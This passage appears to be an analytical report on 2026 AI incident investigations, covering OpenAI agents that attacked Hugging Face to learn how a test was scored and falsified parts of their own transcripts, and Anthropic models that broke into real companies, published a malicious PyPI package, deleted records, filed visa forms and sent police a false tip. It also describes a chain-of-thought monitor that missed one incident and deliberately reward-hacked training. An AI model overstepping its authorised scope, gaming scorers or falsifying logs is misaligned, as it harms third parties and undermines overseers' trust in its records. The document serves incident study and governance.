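The defence has some merit, because nobody could force OpenAI to give the investigators access, and a refusal would have left the public with only the company's account. The investigators also don't seem to have simply written what OpenAI wanted, since they reported falsified records, listed their own mistakes and kept asking for more data until they could measure what was missing. Their findings about the agents therefore deserve a fair amount of trust. But the investigators admit that concern for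 the relationship influenced the report, and readers can't tell which passages it affected. It is more accurate to call this an outside investigation with limited independence. The investigators never set out to examine how OpenAI's staff acted, so the report's silence about them isn't evidence that they acted well or badly.

### Where the reports differ, and what neither covers

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
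|---|---|---|
| How did the intrusion unfold technically? | Detailed account | Partly taken from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Did agents alter their own records? | They tried, without affecting the logs that graders and monitors see | Yes, on a small scale, in about 7% of transcripts |
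| How did training contribute? | It rewarded similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Why did the earlier warnings not stop the tests? | Only a general explanation | Out of scope |
| Will the planned remedies work? | Early experiments of its own | Out of scope |
| Might the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Not examined | Out of scope |

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither account deals with the disagreements between them. The disagreement about motives may be smaller than it looks. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check this carefully and thought the two motives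 were often hard to separate. The motive still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more securely would stop an agent that wanted to copy them but would do little about one trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

The disagreement about altered records is more worrying. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but the transcripts it gave the outside investigators contained false entries. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one the investigators were given. If they read the same one, OpenAI's plan for future safety relies on automated monitoring of records that its agents have already learned to falsify in places. Somebody with access to both logs could settle this quickly by comparing them for the 96 transcripts.

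Nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether the new rules would have changed the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. Checking would require asking the on-call staff what they normally did with such an alert, and whoever approved the restart what they had been told. The outside investigators talked to nine OpenAI researchers, but neither of these was among the investigation's seven questions.

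## Anthropic's 2026 incident reviews and the first rules for investigating AI incidents

When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Staff began the search on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests the same day, and by the next day knew that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. By October Anthropic had found more incidents and changed its explanation of the first three.

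### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

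In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, so in four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a live database. In September Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 read a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had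 already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found some that the first search had missed, and these showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

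On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them. One model used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and another submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy. While working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the police spam filter caught it.

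Claude had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives the dates, citing a State Department official. The department did not process the applications because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

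| What Claude did | When | How Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed | Cause Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into three organisations | April 2026 onwards | Search of 141,006 test runs in July | Up to about three months | At first the test set-up, later also the models' reasoning and recklessness |
| Broke into third parties' systems (early Opus 4.6) | January 2026 | Preparing transcripts for METR in August | About seven months | The same kind of misconfiguration; no detailed study yet |
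| Submitted 20 visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Wider search, apparently in late September | Up to about 13 months | Working round obstacles instead of stopping, its explanation for most of the October cases |
| Sent a false tip to the police | 18 July 2026 | Wider search, on 28 September | Ten weeks | Claude was writing example text, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms |

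After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first checked them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious. Finding those four is a weak test of the search's reliability, because a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. They may also have been easier to find than other cases, since Anthropic had already found them once.

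### From a faulty test to a faulty model

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds a model in a test. On this view, Claude attacked real companies because its instructions had led it to think everything it could reach was simulated. That would suggest fixing the test more than the model.

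By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming poor operational security and two faults in the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In its full assessment on 9 September, it said the models had shown biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also admitted that in July it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. The NTSB avoided the same mistake in Tempe by checking the operator's story against data from her tablet.

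Either a sealed network or a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real company would have prevented all four break-ins, so both explanations pass the simplest test of a cause. Prevention depends on what the model would do the next time a network turns out to be open. There is already some evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A misconfigured network can't explain that case, although unclear instructions might. Anthropic has not yet published its analysis of it.

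### Running the incident again

To see what happens when one thing in an incident changes, researchers can cut the transcript at a chosen action, edit what the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. Anthropic calls this method resampling. Investigators can't do this with people. They couldn't have had the Tempe operator drive up Mill Avenue a hundred more times with her phone in a different place.

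They first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of them. It had called 72% part of the simulation and had not raised the question for the rest.

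This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet. A model that has read it has a reason to discount the same evidence. Suppose it puts the probability that it is on the real internet at 1%, and then sees a web page that is four times as likely to appear there as in a simulation. That probability should rise only to about 4%, but after five such pages it should be about 91%, if each page is independent evidence. The pages are not fully independent, since an elaborate simulation could produce all of them, but Mythos 5 carried on for more than 1,800 actions. The false instruction explains its early steps much better than its later ones.

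Researchers resampled from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test stayed at about 45%. Changing what the model said about its situation barely changed what it did, which is strong evidence against the explanation given in July.

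When researchers added a line saying that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, though their effect might have worn off over a run of many hours.

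The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 had realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often, so the missing rules about scope matter more in its case. The internal research model had stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, which shows that a single run is not a reliable guide to how a model usually behaves.

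These experiments have limits, most of which Anthropic states itself. Edited transcripts never reproduce the original conditions exactly. The model's answers changed with the wording of the questions, and it admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its operators would not read the answer. Other AI models graded most of the results, and staff could not check them all. The use of AI graders is a particular concern because one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

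### Looking for the cause in training

If the model was disposed to behave this way, investigators will want to know where the disposition came from. In its August post, Anthropic suspected reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task properly. In April it had stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than they could check them. During the pause it found problems in more than 10% of the environments, ranging from broken tasks to ones that rewarded cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but people who were behind with their checks and saw many false alarms would have had some reason to dismiss a warning.

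To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

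The September assessment makes that link look weaker. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records. If the environments were rewarding this reasoning directly, it would be expected to become more common as training went on, but it did not. Anthropic found no single root cause. Training a second Mythos 5 without the suspect environments would test the link more directly, but it would be expensive, and Anthropic doesn't report having tried it.

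### An outside inquiry with nothing published yet

Anthropic was again investigating itself, though it counts in the company's favour that its second explanation was less flattering than its first. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. These are much better terms than the outside investigators had at OpenAI. However, METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes no report on the incidents.

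On 28 July METR published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate a model's propensities after an incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

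Anthropic has already done much of this work on itself, so METR's most useful contribution may be to repeat some of the experiments with its own questions and graders. If those experiments confirmed the 45% figure, readers would no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone for it. The interviews also matter, because neither of Anthropic's accounts contains much about what people did.

### Sorting the causes of the PyPI attack

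An investigator who concentrates on the model can easily forget the rest of the system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework that makes this less likely. It divides causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
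- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Using the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Investigators need different records for each group. For system factors, they need training documents and a log of changes to the model, and for contextual factors, they need user prompts, outside information and details of the tools. Cognitive errors show up mainly in the chain of thought and the agent's actions. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings.

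Applied to the Mythos 5 incident, the framework gives something like this:

| Type of factor | What may have contributed | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | Rewards for finishing a task by any means | Training records, and a model trained without the suspect environments |
| System: instructions | A false statement that there was no internet | The system prompt, and reruns without the statement |
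| Context: task | No list of permitted targets | The prompt, and reruns with a list |
| Context: tools | An open network connection | Network settings and logs |
| Cognitive: understanding | Taking genuine security certificates for fakes, and the date 2026 for proof of a staged scene | The chain of thought beside what the model saw |
| Cognitive: decision | Going ahead while unsure whether the target was real | Actions in reruns with stronger evidence |

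Observation is missing from the table because the model did notice the signs. It wrote that PyPI's defences against bots "smells like the REAL internet", then talked itself out of the idea in its next step. Training a model to look harder for evidence would therefore be a poor remedy. Anthropic's new rules for its testing partners address several rows of the table. Partners must list what is in scope, check that the network is closed and confirm that the exercise can be solved. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

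Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as a model, but their framework lacks HFACS's levels for supervision and the organisation. The table therefore has no row for the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Somebody at each company presumably thought that the network was closed or that the other company had checked it, and an investigator would want to know why. Anthropic says that, in keeping with a blameless postmortem culture, it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This is generous to Irregular, but it doesn't explain how two companies that specialise in this work left internet access open for months.

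Outsiders usually have far less information. Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The remedy depends on which happened, and only Microsoft had the logs.

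Developers also have to keep the logs long enough. Anthropic could find visa applications from August 2025 more than a year later because it still had the transcripts. According to Ezell and colleagues, it normally kept organisations' data for 30 days in 2025, and it had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. If a customer's agent had sent those applications, there would probably have been nothing left to search. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records for longer when an agent can spend money or use people's accounts, which seems a fair compromise with privacy.

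### What the law requires companies to report

Anthropic carried out its searches voluntarily. Lawmakers have begun to require reports of some AI incidents, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain:

| Law | What a company has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
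| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | |

On a plain reading, the California law would not have covered any of Anthropic's incidents, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to deceive it. The European definition might cover the theft of user data by Opus 4.7, if the data belonged to Europeans. Neither would cover the visa forms or the police tip. These laws mostly deal with harm that has already happened, so they would leave out the harmless warnings that hospitals and airlines try to collect as near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording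 near misses in AI.

The count also depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic treated four runs of Opus 4.7 against the same company as one incident, which is reasonable, but another laboratory might have reported four. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsettled questions. Until someone settles it, we can learn little about which laboratories are safer by comparing their incident counts.

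The White House went further on the day of Anthropic's October disclosure, when the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit, told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence. It called the process "not optional" but, as PJ Media points out, named no penalty. Its demands concern notification and repair, so a company could meet them all without finding out why the incident happened.

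European rules come closer to requiring companies to explain why an incident happened. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed companies to supply a root-cause analysis with their reports of serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not described how to do the analysis. The NHS's old framework did specify a method, but the reports written under it were often weak.

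### Should somebody else investigate?

None of these laws creates an AI equivalent of the NTSB. Ezell and colleagues argue convincingly that outsiders should analyse incidents, because developers have little incentive to publish unwelcome findings and may not use the best methods. They want governments to make companies keep records and share them with investigators, and to develop the technical skill to use those records. They warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse an AI incident in depth. Even Anthropic's own specialists needed several methods and still disagreed with their first conclusion.

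Compulsion might also make companies less willing to look for incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting them. Anthropic went through hundreds of millions of transcripts that no law required it to read, found a false police tip that had done little damage, and reported it. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", and their criticism was fair, since Anthropic took nine days to tell them after finding the tip. But a lawyer at another company might conclude from this that it is safer not to search.

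Relying on goodwill can delay investigations. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and until then, organisations with intruders in their systems could not learn about it from Anthropic, the only company that held the evidence. Denmark's aviation law dealt with a similar conflict by making reports compulsory while protecting the people who made them. An AI law could likewise require companies to preserve transcripts and warn victims within days, while limiting the use of the companies' internal analysis in court. This protection should not extend to a company that hides or destroys its records.

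Lawmakers should also allow more time to explain an incident than to warn about it. Anthropic published its first explanation in July, six days after finding the break-ins, and took almost six more weeks to work out that it had been too lenient in judging the model. Under a 15-day deadline for finding the root cause, it would have submitted the first explanation.
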